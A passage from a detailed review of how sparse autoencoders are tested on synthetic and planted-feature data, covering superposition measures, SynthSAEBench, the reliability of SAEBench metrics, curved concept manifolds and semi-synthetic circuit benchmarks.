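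Even so, the small gaps in probing and interpretability seriously weaken those scores as evidence of recovery. A dictionary for this layer has 73,728 latents, so some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and probing selects those. A description can predict when a latent fires even if the network never uses that direction. Editing can succeed by combining many latents, none of which corresponds to a feature.

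None of the scores compares the learned directions with the correct ones, because the correct ones are unknown. The baselines show that an SAE can score high with wrong directions. A small gap between trained and frozen SAEs doesn't prove that the trained one failed to find the features, only that the score can't be used to determine whether it did.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that scores on real activations can't measure recovery, but they rely on these scores when they discuss TopK. Frozen versions of TopK also score close to the trained one on real activations, and they infer that TopK's success with planted features was an artifact of the simple set-up. But TopK might be much better than BatchTopK at finding real features without scoring any higher. The drop from 99.9% to 43% is stronger evidence that TopK's success depends on the set-up, since ground truth was available in both cases.

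### Measuring superposition with an autoencoder

Some researchers use SAEs to measure a property of the network as a whole. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, want to know how many features a layer represents for each of its neurons. They calculate this in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the layer and run it on many inputs.
2. For each latent i, calculate pᵢ, its share of the total activity of all latents.
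3. Calculate the number of effective features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which uses Shannon's formula for entropy.
4. Divide F by the number of neurons N. The result, ψ = F/N, is the measure of superposition.

If five latents have equal shares of the activity, F is 5, and ψ is 2.5 in a layer with two neurons. If one latent accounts for 80% of the activity and the other four for 5% each, F falls to about 2.2 and ψ to 1.1. The measure therefore gives little weight to features that are rare or weak.

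#### The check on toy networks

Bereska and colleagues test the measure on 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each network is trained to compress 20 known features into five neurons and then rebuild them. The networks differ in how sparse the features are, and those with sparser features pack more features into the five neurons.

The measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the superposition visible in the networks' weights. That figure comes from applying the formula, without an SAE, directly to the weight matrix, which has one column for each true feature. A much simpler measure, the sum of the squared weights divided by N, also reaches 0.99, so this result doesn't favour the new measure.

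The more relevant figure comes from SAEs with 40 latents, trained only on the toy networks' activations. With these SAEs, the measure has a correlation of 0.94 with the values from the weights, while the simpler measure fails badly. This is good evidence that the calculation can still work when it uses an SAE. But it is close to a same-model test, because the five neurons' activations are exactly a weighted sum of sparse, non-negative features, as the SAE assumes. The toy network learns its own directions, so they are not planted, but the researcher can read them from the weights.

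Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a measure that always returned twice the correct value would still have a correlation of 1. Bereska and colleagues mostly recommend using their measure to compare networks rather than to count features.

#### Networks without known features

They then apply the measure to other networks, most of which have no known list of features. Several results check whether it behaves sensibly:

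- For a network that learns whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, the count levelled off as the SAE grew, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, because the SAE split features into ever smaller pieces.
- In similar networks, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to 50%. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the networks store each feature in several neurons for safety and have room for fewer features.
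- A network learning addition modulo 53 first memorized examples and then suddenly learned the general rule. The count fell sharply at that point.

The most direct check uses Tracr, a tool that turns short human-written programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Bereska and colleagues compressed networks that reverse or sort a sequence, expecting to validate the measure at several levels of superposition. But ψ rose only to about 1, and further compression made the networks fail at their task. They think this is because these tasks use most features on every input, so the features can't share neurons. They count the result as indirect evidence for the measure, since it detected almost no superposition where there was probably little to find. The experiment could not show whether the measure is accurate when superposition is high.

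Their largest set of experiments concerns image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks easier to fool with small changes to an image. If so, training a network to resist such changes should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depends on the task and the size of the network. The number of features as much as doubled when there were two classes of image, but fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features.

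Comparisons like this assume that the SAE misses a similar share of features in every network. The tests with planted features give a reason to doubt that, because TopK recovered far fewer features when only their firing rates changed. Training a classifier to resist small changes could easily alter how often its features fire. Part of a drop in the feature count could then come from the SAE missing more features. Bereska and colleagues use the ReLU design, and their measure gives rare features little weight, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it in a toy network with known features and changing firing rates.

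The paper also applies the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using SAEs trained by other researchers. The counts are highest in an early layer, fall in the middle of the network and rise again later. The paper gives two figures for the layer with the highest count, 5,600 effective features in one passage and about 10,000 in another. In a toy network, the weights would show which figure is closer to the true number.

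## SynthSAEBench: a more realistic generator of the same form

Most tests with planted features let the features fire independently and give the SAE enough latents for all of them. Neither condition is likely to hold in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) drops both conditions but still builds every activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer the benchmark as a complement to SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs on real language models. SAEBench scores are often too noisy to separate similar designs. The synthetic scores vary much less, and when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design five times, the spread was mostly too small to see on their plots. The data are also quick to generate, since one graphics processor can produce 100 million activations in about five minutes.

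### How the generator works

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their directions start out random, and a short optimization then reduces the overlaps between them. Each feature also has a firing rate, which ranges from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. The rates follow a Zipfian distribution, a long-tailed pattern also found in word frequencies. To make one activation, the generator goes through five steps:

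1. Draw one number per feature from a Gaussian distribution in which the numbers are correlated.
2. Let a feature fire if its number exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645.
3. Draw a strength for each feature that fires, averaging 5 for the most common feature and 4 for the rarest.
4. Apply the hierarchy, which switches some of these features off again.
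5. Multiply each remaining feature's direction by its strength, and add the results to a constant vector.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees with 85 features each, and the other 5,504 features are outside it. A child feature such as "violin" can fire only if its parent, "musical instrument", fires. If several children of the same parent would fire, the generator keeps one at random. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the children's initial firing rates to make up for the firings that step 4 removes. On average, 34 features are active at once.

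The correlations in step 1 are weak by comparison. They come from 25 random factors shared by all the features. The settings imply a typical correlation of about 0.05 between two features' numbers. Two independent features that each fire on 5% of inputs would fire together on 0.25% of them. A correlation of 0.05 between their numbers raises that to 0.31%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also vary the setting that controls these correlations, from 0 to 0.25, and find only modest effects. However, the generator shrinks the shared factors whenever they would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 16,384 features, this happens once the setting reaches about 0.13, so the typical correlation never rises above about 0.08. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of strong correlations outside the trees.

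Every SAE in the benchmark has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. The smaller size also removes the exact solution built into earlier tests, because 4,096 latents can't hold all the planted directions. Training then rewards latents for mixing several features, a failure known as hedging.

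The generator still builds each activation in the same basic form as the decoder, as a constant plus a sparse sum of fixed directions with non-negative weights, with nothing else added. The directions also don't depend on what the features mean, so a parent feature's direction is no closer to its children's than to any other feature's. In a real network, "violin" and "cello" might well have similar directions.

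### What the SAEs recovered

The benchmark compares five SAE designs: the original ReLU design, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left for a fixed number of steps.

Two scores measure feature quality. MCC is the average cosine similarity between learned and planted directions, after pairing them one to one to maximize the total. F1 treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to its direction. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that occur when that feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires.

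Matryoshka SAEs led on both scores, with a best F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels to detect the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974. The two figures do not cover exactly the same features, because the SAE's F1 is an average over its latents and several latents can track one feature. But the classifiers' score shows that the activations contain nearly all the information needed to detect the common features.

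Interference is mild enough in 768 dimensions to make this possible. By the calculation in the previous section, the typical false reading from an inactive feature is √(34/768), or about 0.21, times the strength of an active feature, compared with 0.45 times in 100 dimensions. An inactive feature would therefore almost never give as high a reading as a typical active one.

Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on feature quality. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more, and Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less. Its MCC and F1 still fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

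An untrained dictionary would show a similar trend. With 4,096 random directions, 25 rounds of picking and subtracting would remove about 72% of an activation's squared length in 256 dimensions, 35% in 768 and 19% in 1,536. The share is larger in a small space because some direction always lies fairly close to what is left after each round.

### Is the benchmark a best case?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a best-case scenario for SAEs, because the linear superposition hypothesis holds by construction. If so, a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model, and researchers can discard it before spending money on larger experiments.

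The benchmark is still difficult in one respect, because its planted directions overlap substantially. The absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a space of 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would have closest neighbours with cosines below 0.1. They consider 0.15 reasonable for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but larger models could well be easier in this respect.

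The variations in SynthSAEBench also show that a design that fails on one version of the generator won't necessarily fail on another. The original ReLU design did poorly on every measure when the hierarchy was deeper, but it had the highest MCC of all five designs when feature strengths varied widely. A researcher who discarded designs based on the first version would have thrown out the one that found the most accurate directions in the second.

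Training settings can also affect a method's result on the benchmark. For JumpReLU, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took a training procedure used on language models and adjusted some of its settings to work better on the synthetic data. Without this step, someone might have blamed a poor result on JumpReLU's design. A failure on the benchmark is a good reason to look for the cause, but only weak evidence that the method would fail elsewhere.

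### Five familiar patterns

The case for applying the results to language models rests on resemblance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list four patterns that earlier studies had found with real SAEs, and they treat a fifth, the last below, as further support:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good features despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction despite poor features.
- Classifiers trained with labels detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
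- A higher L0 improves recall at the cost of precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well.

We can learn little about the generator from some of these matches. A classifier trained on the correct labels should detect a feature better than a latent learned without them. Letting more latents fire will usually raise recall and lower precision, whatever the data. Matching Pursuit's good reconstruction follows from the way it selects latents.

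The Matryoshka result is more specific, but the generator may favour Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka training encourages the first latents to represent common, general concepts, and two thirds of the planted features belong to trees that run from general to specific. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation because earlier studies, including their own, had found that SAEs struggle with them, so they based their choice of generator at least partly on known SAE behaviour.

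Nothing in SynthSAEBench suggests that the generator was adjusted until the five patterns appeared. Matryoshka SAEs also kept their lead on feature quality under most changes to the correlations, firing rates and hierarchy, so the lead doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings. But the hierarchy experiment only makes the trees deeper. Removing the trees would better test whether the lead depends on them. If it does, the benchmark is evidence for Matryoshka SAEs only to the extent that real features form similar trees.

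Even if all the patterns matched, the underlying process could still differ. The phylogenetics simulations had as much repeated change as real characters, but the two were still not equally hard to analyse.

### Where the bottleneck is

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs fail even on data whose features are linear by construction. They therefore object to a common explanation for SAE failures on language models, which is that the models' features aren't linear. They conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training, "not in the representation hypothesis".

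The first half of the conclusion is well supported for this generator. The labelled classifiers show that the information is present, so the SAEs lose it through their design, size or training. An SAE could fail on a real model whether or not the model's features are linear, so such a failure is weak evidence against linear features.

The second half doesn't follow, because an experiment in which the hypothesis is always true can't show whether it is true of a language model. On real activations, SAEs might handle linear features badly and some features might also be partly nonlinear. The experiment has no mismatch error, so it can't show how large that error is on real data.

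A reader might suspect that a dictionary of 4,096 latents is too small for 16,384 features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not train an SAE with enough latents for comparison. They see the problem to solve as recovering clean features with a dictionary that is too small.

A later experiment suggests that F1, at least, can improve a great deal without more realistic assumptions about the data. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's creators describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve SAEs on the benchmark overnight. By morning, the best F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, it reached 0.97, matching the classifiers. One of the changes was an encoder based on an algorithm from a 2010 dictionary learning paper, combined with Matryoshka training.

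This supports the view that SAE designs caused much of the original gap. It also weakens any general warning against more elaborate encoders that rests on the Matching Pursuit results, because a different elaborate encoder raised the score.

The success may not carry over to other data. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the researcher suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimizing for this one synthetic model, and plans a set of models with different properties. Testing on fresh activations from the same generator would not reveal the over-optimization, because they would have the same features, firing rates and trees. An automated search can try hundreds of designs against the known answer, so it can adapt to a generator much faster than a person tuning one setting by hand.

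Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real concepts may not be linear directions, and that real dependencies between features are probably more complicated than the generator's trees and correlations. They also had to choose the number of features, the degree of overlap and the amount of hierarchy themselves, because nobody knows the right values for a language model. They consider the most important limitation to be the "unknown unknowns", things that happen in real networks but that nobody has thought to simulate.

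### A different ranking from the random-baseline study

Matryoshka SAEs did badly in the planted-feature test by Korznikov and colleagues, which differs from SynthSAEBench in several ways.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Average number active | 20 | 34 |
| Firing | Independent | Correlated, with trees |
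| Main measure | Share of features matched with a cosine above 0.8 | MCC and F1 |
| Matryoshka | 7–9%, level with BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Best of five designs |
| TopK | Best, at 43% | Not included |

The measures alone could cause some disagreement. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, even a perfect dictionary would recover only 25% of the planted features on the measure in the middle column, but its MCC and F1 would both be 1, because MCC averages over matched pairs and F1 averages over latents.

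Interference is also much worse in 100 dimensions, where each input produces about 40 false readings larger than a typical active feature's. The same calculation for SynthSAEBench gives one such reading in about 60 inputs. A design that copes with one level of interference might fail at the other.

But the generator can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, using the settings from their own experiments. They measured recovery by the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features, where 1 is perfect recovery.

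| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last, although it came first on the same generator in the benchmark's own results. Korznikov and colleagues write that the results confirm their findings. This is true of TopK's lead, but they don't discuss the reversal for Matryoshka.

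The difference in scoring probably explains only part of it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79 for 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark, including JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The corresponding scores in the table are lower, from 0.309 to 0.499, even though taking a maximum can match several directions to the same feature and MCC can't. TopK's score of 0.825 also shows that high scores were possible in this set-up.

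Training is a more likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the auxiliary loss, an extra training term that revives latents that have stopped firing, to suit Matryoshka SAEs, and found that this improved the results, particularly at low L0. They also adjusted JumpReLU. Korznikov and colleagues reused settings from a different generator, and their two values of k lie on either side of the true average of 34. A clean comparison would tune all the designs, including TopK, with equal effort and score them on the same measures.

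Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success with planted features to the simplicity of their own generator, but TopK kept its lead in the table, where features were correlated and arranged in trees. Its success might still depend on something the two generators share, such as linear directions.

### Using planted features to test the metrics

The scores that researchers use on real models need testing too. Chanin uses SynthSAEBench to examine three metrics from SAEBench. Automated interpretability needs readable text and causal editing needs a working language model, so artificial activations can't test either of them. One of the three is sparse probing, the probing test from the previous section. The other two are:

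- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one class, such as one profession, and checks whether detection of the other classes survives.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased examples, for instance ones where every doctor is a man. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced examples.

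The synthetic versions use planted features and simple combinations of them in place of concepts. The 35 trained SAEs cover the benchmark's five designs at seven levels of L0. Chanin adds a perfect oracle and three damaged SAEs, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder. The oracle contains the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and returns their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1.

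A good metric should rank the trained SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does, but it should not do so on tasks about the 12,288 rarer features. Chanin assumes the SAEs do not represent these features and uses them as a negative control. The table gives rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Metric | Common features | Rarer features (control) |
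|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | – |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single common features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC values differed widely. TPP with the usual 10 latents is uncorrelated with MCC and has a strong negative correlation with F1 (−0.69).

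SCR with 10 latents gives the perfect oracle a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although it looks acceptable in the table. This may be because the oracle stores each feature in a single latent, so removing ten latents would include nine that are unrelated or only loosely related to the bias. Removing 500 would do much more damage of this kind, which fits the negative correlation.

#### Whether the same objection applies

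Metrics, like reconstruction methods, make assumptions about the data. Sparse probing, TPP and SCR all assume that a concept corresponds to a small number of latents in a good SAE. The synthetic tasks satisfy this assumption, since each concept is one planted feature or a combination of two or three. A metric that succeeds on these tasks has passed a test on data that fits its assumption, but it might still fail on concepts that a language model represents in some other way.

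The failures are harder to dismiss. SCR penalized a perfect answer on synthetic data built to suit it, so unrealistic features can't explain the result. The main doubt is whether the synthetic version of SCR is faithful to the original, which uses real text about people's professions. The synthetic version has only 9 to 12 tasks in each of three random draws, and all of them involve pairs of features that can occur together.

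Chanin also changes the generator so that features fire less often, fire more often, or vary more in strength. For SCR with 10 latents, the correlation with MCC among trained SAEs was 0.30, −0.10 and 0.90 respectively. He considers this swing too large to be noise in the choice of tasks. But each figure comes from only five SAEs, and with so few, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5 even if SCR were unrelated to MCC. The swing is therefore a reason to test more generators, but it doesn't prove that SCR's reliability depends on the generator.

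Another difficulty with using this generator to judge SAEBench is that part of the evidence for SynthSAEBench's realism comes from its agreement with SAEBench results on language models. If some of SAEBench's metrics are unreliable, the patterns they showed in language models are less certain, and so is SynthSAEBench's resemblance to those models.

#### Checks on a real model

Chanin avoids this circularity by also testing the metrics on Gemma 2 2B. Nobody knows the model's true features, but a researcher can damage an SAE and check whether its scores fall. Shuffling the decoder gives each latent another latent's direction while leaving the encoder intact. The table shows how this changes the scores of one published SAE, and includes the scores of a random SAE with the same L0.

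| Version | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | Causal editing | SCR, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability can't detect the shuffle because they use only the encoder. Causal editing, SCR and TPP do detect it. SCR can therefore detect severe damage, even though it ranks working SAEs badly. The random SAE's probing score of 0.744 is high enough that someone might mistake it for a weak but genuine result.

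MCC has a similar limitation. It is computed from the best pairing between two sets of directions, and shuffling the decoder doesn't change the set, so a shuffled SAE would have exactly the same MCC as the original. F1 would normally fall, because each latent would be scored as a detector for the wrong feature. Even when the true features are known, the researcher still has to decide which parts of the SAE to score.

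Chanin also tracked the scores of four SAEs as they trained on Gemma 2 2B. When 500 latents were removed, both TPP and SCR fell during training. When the usual 10 were removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. More training doesn't necessarily produce truer features, but a score that tends to be higher for less-trained SAEs is a poor measure of progress. Together with the oracle result, this strongly supports his advice to stop using TPP and SCR.

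Even the better metrics often fail to detect small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed a difference between variants that he could confidently separate from chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5, and one came from causal editing. He found that version of sparse probing the most reliable of the quality metrics. For several other scores, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant came out best in each of the three training runs.

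## Curved features and real networks: changing the generator

SynthSAEBench varies how often features fire and which ones fire together, but every feature is a single direction. Some concepts don't fit a single direction well. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and a language model might store them as points on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations made from circles and other curved shapes, which it calls manifolds.

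### A circle in an autoencoder

Suppose a feature adds the point (cos θ, sin θ) in some plane to the activation. Two signed coordinates describe every such point exactly. But an SAE's latents are usually zero or positive, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions. Three directions 120 degrees apart cover the whole plane, with at most two latents active at a time. If only one latent can be active, the SAE needs many directions, each covering an arc of the circle, and the fit is approximate.

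| Directions in the plane | Latents active at once | Share of squared length missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2, signed weights | 2 | 0% |
| 3, nonnegative weights | 2 | 0% |
| 4, nonnegative weights | 1 | 18% |
| 8, nonnegative weights | 1 | 5% |
| 16, nonnegative weights | 1 | 1.3% |

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that a sparsity penalty pushes SAEs towards the lower rows, because it penalises having many directions in the dictionary less than having an extra active latent on every input.

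The three-direction solution still works if we rotate all three directions by the same angle, so two training runs can produce different directions from the same data. We can't check those directions with a score such as MCC, because the circle contains no planted direction to compare them with. We can't detect the problem from reconstruction quality either, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an SAE can still reconstruct activations whose features violate its assumptions.

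### Forty-eight shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues' generator has 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each shape lies in its own randomly oriented subspace, and all have the same average size. To make an activation, the generator picks four shapes, draws a random point on each, and adds the points together with almost no noise. Bhalla and colleagues train TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, using nine values of k from 3 to 25.

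The generator and the decoder still share sparse addition. They no longer share the assumption that each feature has one direction. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a shape:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on the shape. The group has no more latents than the shape's subspace has dimensions.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, so the shape's latents rarely fire together.
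- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions and fire in shifting combinations.

As k rises, the SAEs go from shattering to capture to dilution. In the paper's results, the best k for capture depends on the measure. The capture score peaks near k = 4, but the latents separate most cleanly into one group per shape when k is about 8 to 16.

The higher range makes more sense. If a line segment counts as one dimension, the subspaces have one to four dimensions, and four random shapes have an average total of 10.5 coordinates. At k = 4, the SAE has only one latent per shape, which should favour shattering. A circle centred on zero also cannot meet the strict definition of capture, because two nonnegative latents can reconstruct less than 75% of it.

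The artificial data are easier than they look because they contain no superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition, which requires the dimensions of the subspaces to add up to more than the dimensions of the activation. Here they add up to 126, and the activation has 128, so a linear map can recover every coordinate of every shape. An SAE could give each coordinate one latent for positive values and one for negative values, which would take 252 of the 512 latents, with at most 16 active at once.

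An almost exact solution therefore exists whenever k is 16 or more, and it uses a small fixed group of latents for each shape. The SAEs still became diluted at high k, so training must have led to a different solution, and the curvature of the shapes alone can't explain the failure. A test of curved features in superposition would need more shapes or fewer dimensions.

### Circles and mixtures in real networks

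Bhalla and colleagues then train five SAE designs on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They study concepts such as days, years, ages and temperatures, using prompts in which little else changes. Rebuilding a concept took many more latents than the concept had dimensions, and they classify this as dilution. When the concept was years, some latents responded to the final digit and fired once every ten years, while others encoded the decade. But nobody knows exactly what a concept contributes to a real activation, so this test is less direct than the one with planted shapes.

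Curved shapes in activations matter more if the network computes with them. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 31 and 29 of the 49 questions correctly. The researchers then took the activation at the word naming the day, moved its position on the model's circle of days to a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can use it.

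The days could still be seven separate features whose directions happen to form a ring. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. This suggests a continuous quantity, but a mixture of separate Sunday and Monday features could produce the same positions.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another departure from the sparse linear generator, based on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. Each attention head, a component that gathers information from other parts of the image, outputs a weighted average of several vectors, and the network adds the outputs of its heads. The paper therefore proposes that an activation is a sum of mixtures, for instance one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. The possible activations then form a Minkowski sum, the set of all totals obtained by adding one possible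 mixture from each group.

In each mixture the weights add up to 1, so making an object browner makes it less of every other colour. This causes an ambiguity like the one in Wirgin's mirror. Suppose we add a vector c to every colour and subtract c from every texture. If every activation contains one mixture of each kind, the total stays the same:

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ + c) + Σ vⱼ(bⱼ − c) = Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ vⱼbⱼ.

No method could recover the original colour vectors from such activations without another assumption. Fel and colleagues also find that some of the model's structure, including information about position in the image, is dense. Their evidence for the Minkowski account is preliminary, but the account gives testers specific alternatives to simulate.

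Another approach is to study what SAEs fail to rebuild. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. They suggest that the unpredictable part might be a different kind of error from the rest. Searching for better latents on each input reduced that part very slightly, so the encoder's mistakes are probably not its main cause.

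This doesn't prove that the missing features are curved, because SAEs also leave errors on data made from linear features, and some of those errors could be hard to predict linearly. Running the same analysis on SynthSAEBench would show how much linearly unpredictable error arises without curved features.

### Putting artificial activations into GPT-2

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, compare artificial activations with real ones by observing how the model reacts to them. They take a real activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small and push it towards a target in 100 equal steps. At some point the activation in the final layer starts to change rapidly. This tends to happen earlier when the target is a real activation than when it is a random one.

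They build two main kinds of artificial target from an SAE's latents. The baseline version replaces each active latent with another that fires about equally often. The structured version also reproduces how similar the active latents' directions are to the strongest latent's direction. The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when they are identical.

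| Target | Average step with the fastest change | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Baseline latents | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

Both artificial versions are sums of fixed directions, so the improvement from 0.28 to 0.11 came from a better choice of which directions to combine. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from how features occur together, which a linear generator can imitate. Part of the improvement arose because the structured targets lie closer to the starting point. The gap between the two versions narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues adjusted the step size for distance.

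The structured activations did worse in another test. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the final layer. The plateaus around structured activations were less pronounced, and the SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. Like the independent chains in the protein experiments, the generator matched the properties its designers measured but missed another. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with newer models and SAEs.

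### The case for linear features

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong hypothesis that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak hypothesis that they represent some this way. The circles are evidence against the strong hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models, but still considers linear tools useful because many features are approximately linear.

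Defenders of linear features can point out that a circle of days lies in a flat plane and adds to the rest of the activation like any other feature. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this sense. In GPT-2, they ranked 1,000 groups of latents by how likely each was to form a genuine two-dimensional feature. The circles of days, months and years ranked high, but they found few others that they could interpret, and they don't know why.

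Some apparent curvature may come from looking for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues recount work on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when researchers had them tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network had stored the board linearly, in terms of the player about to move rather than black and white.

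Theory also shows that linear storage could hold enough features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if few features are active at once, the number a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, and the next layer can still read them linearly. It does not prove that training produces this kind of storage.

The most useful defence makes predictions that could fail. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Under this assumption, they prove that a well-trained SAE with too few latents should recover the most common features, and that larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones. Earlier studies had found that features tend to split into narrower ones as SAEs grow, so predicting that larger SAEs would keep the common features was risky.

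Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, mostly found no directions shared between different kinds of text, and the shared fraction was never more than 15%.

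This is good evidence of stable structure, and it tests the linear model's predictions on real data instead of scoring a method on data from that model. But Peng and colleagues did not repeat the test on curved data, so we don't know how many features would persist there. A ring of seven well-separated days might also give the same seven directions every time. Their proofs require any small group of directions to be independent, which excludes the three directions that share a plane in the circle example. The same network could therefore have many stable directions and some curved features.

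### Transformers with a known circuit

To learn how a network computes its answers, researchers also search for circuits, which are sets of components, such as attention heads, that together produce a behaviour. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues, 2024) provides transformers trained to contain known circuits, so that these search methods can be tested. The networks are semi-synthetic because people design the circuits but training sets the weights.

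The procedure starts with a short program, which Tracr turns into a transformer with a known circuit. A second transformer then learns to carry out the same computation:

1. Run both transformers on two inputs.
2. In each transformer, copy the activation of one circuit component from one run into the other.
3. Adjust the second transformer until its output changes in the same way as that of the Tracr version.
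4. Also train it so that components outside the circuit don't affect the output.

InterpBench contains 85 such transformers, plus one with a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2. Their weights look more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do, so a method can't succeed by exploiting the odd appearance of compiled weights.

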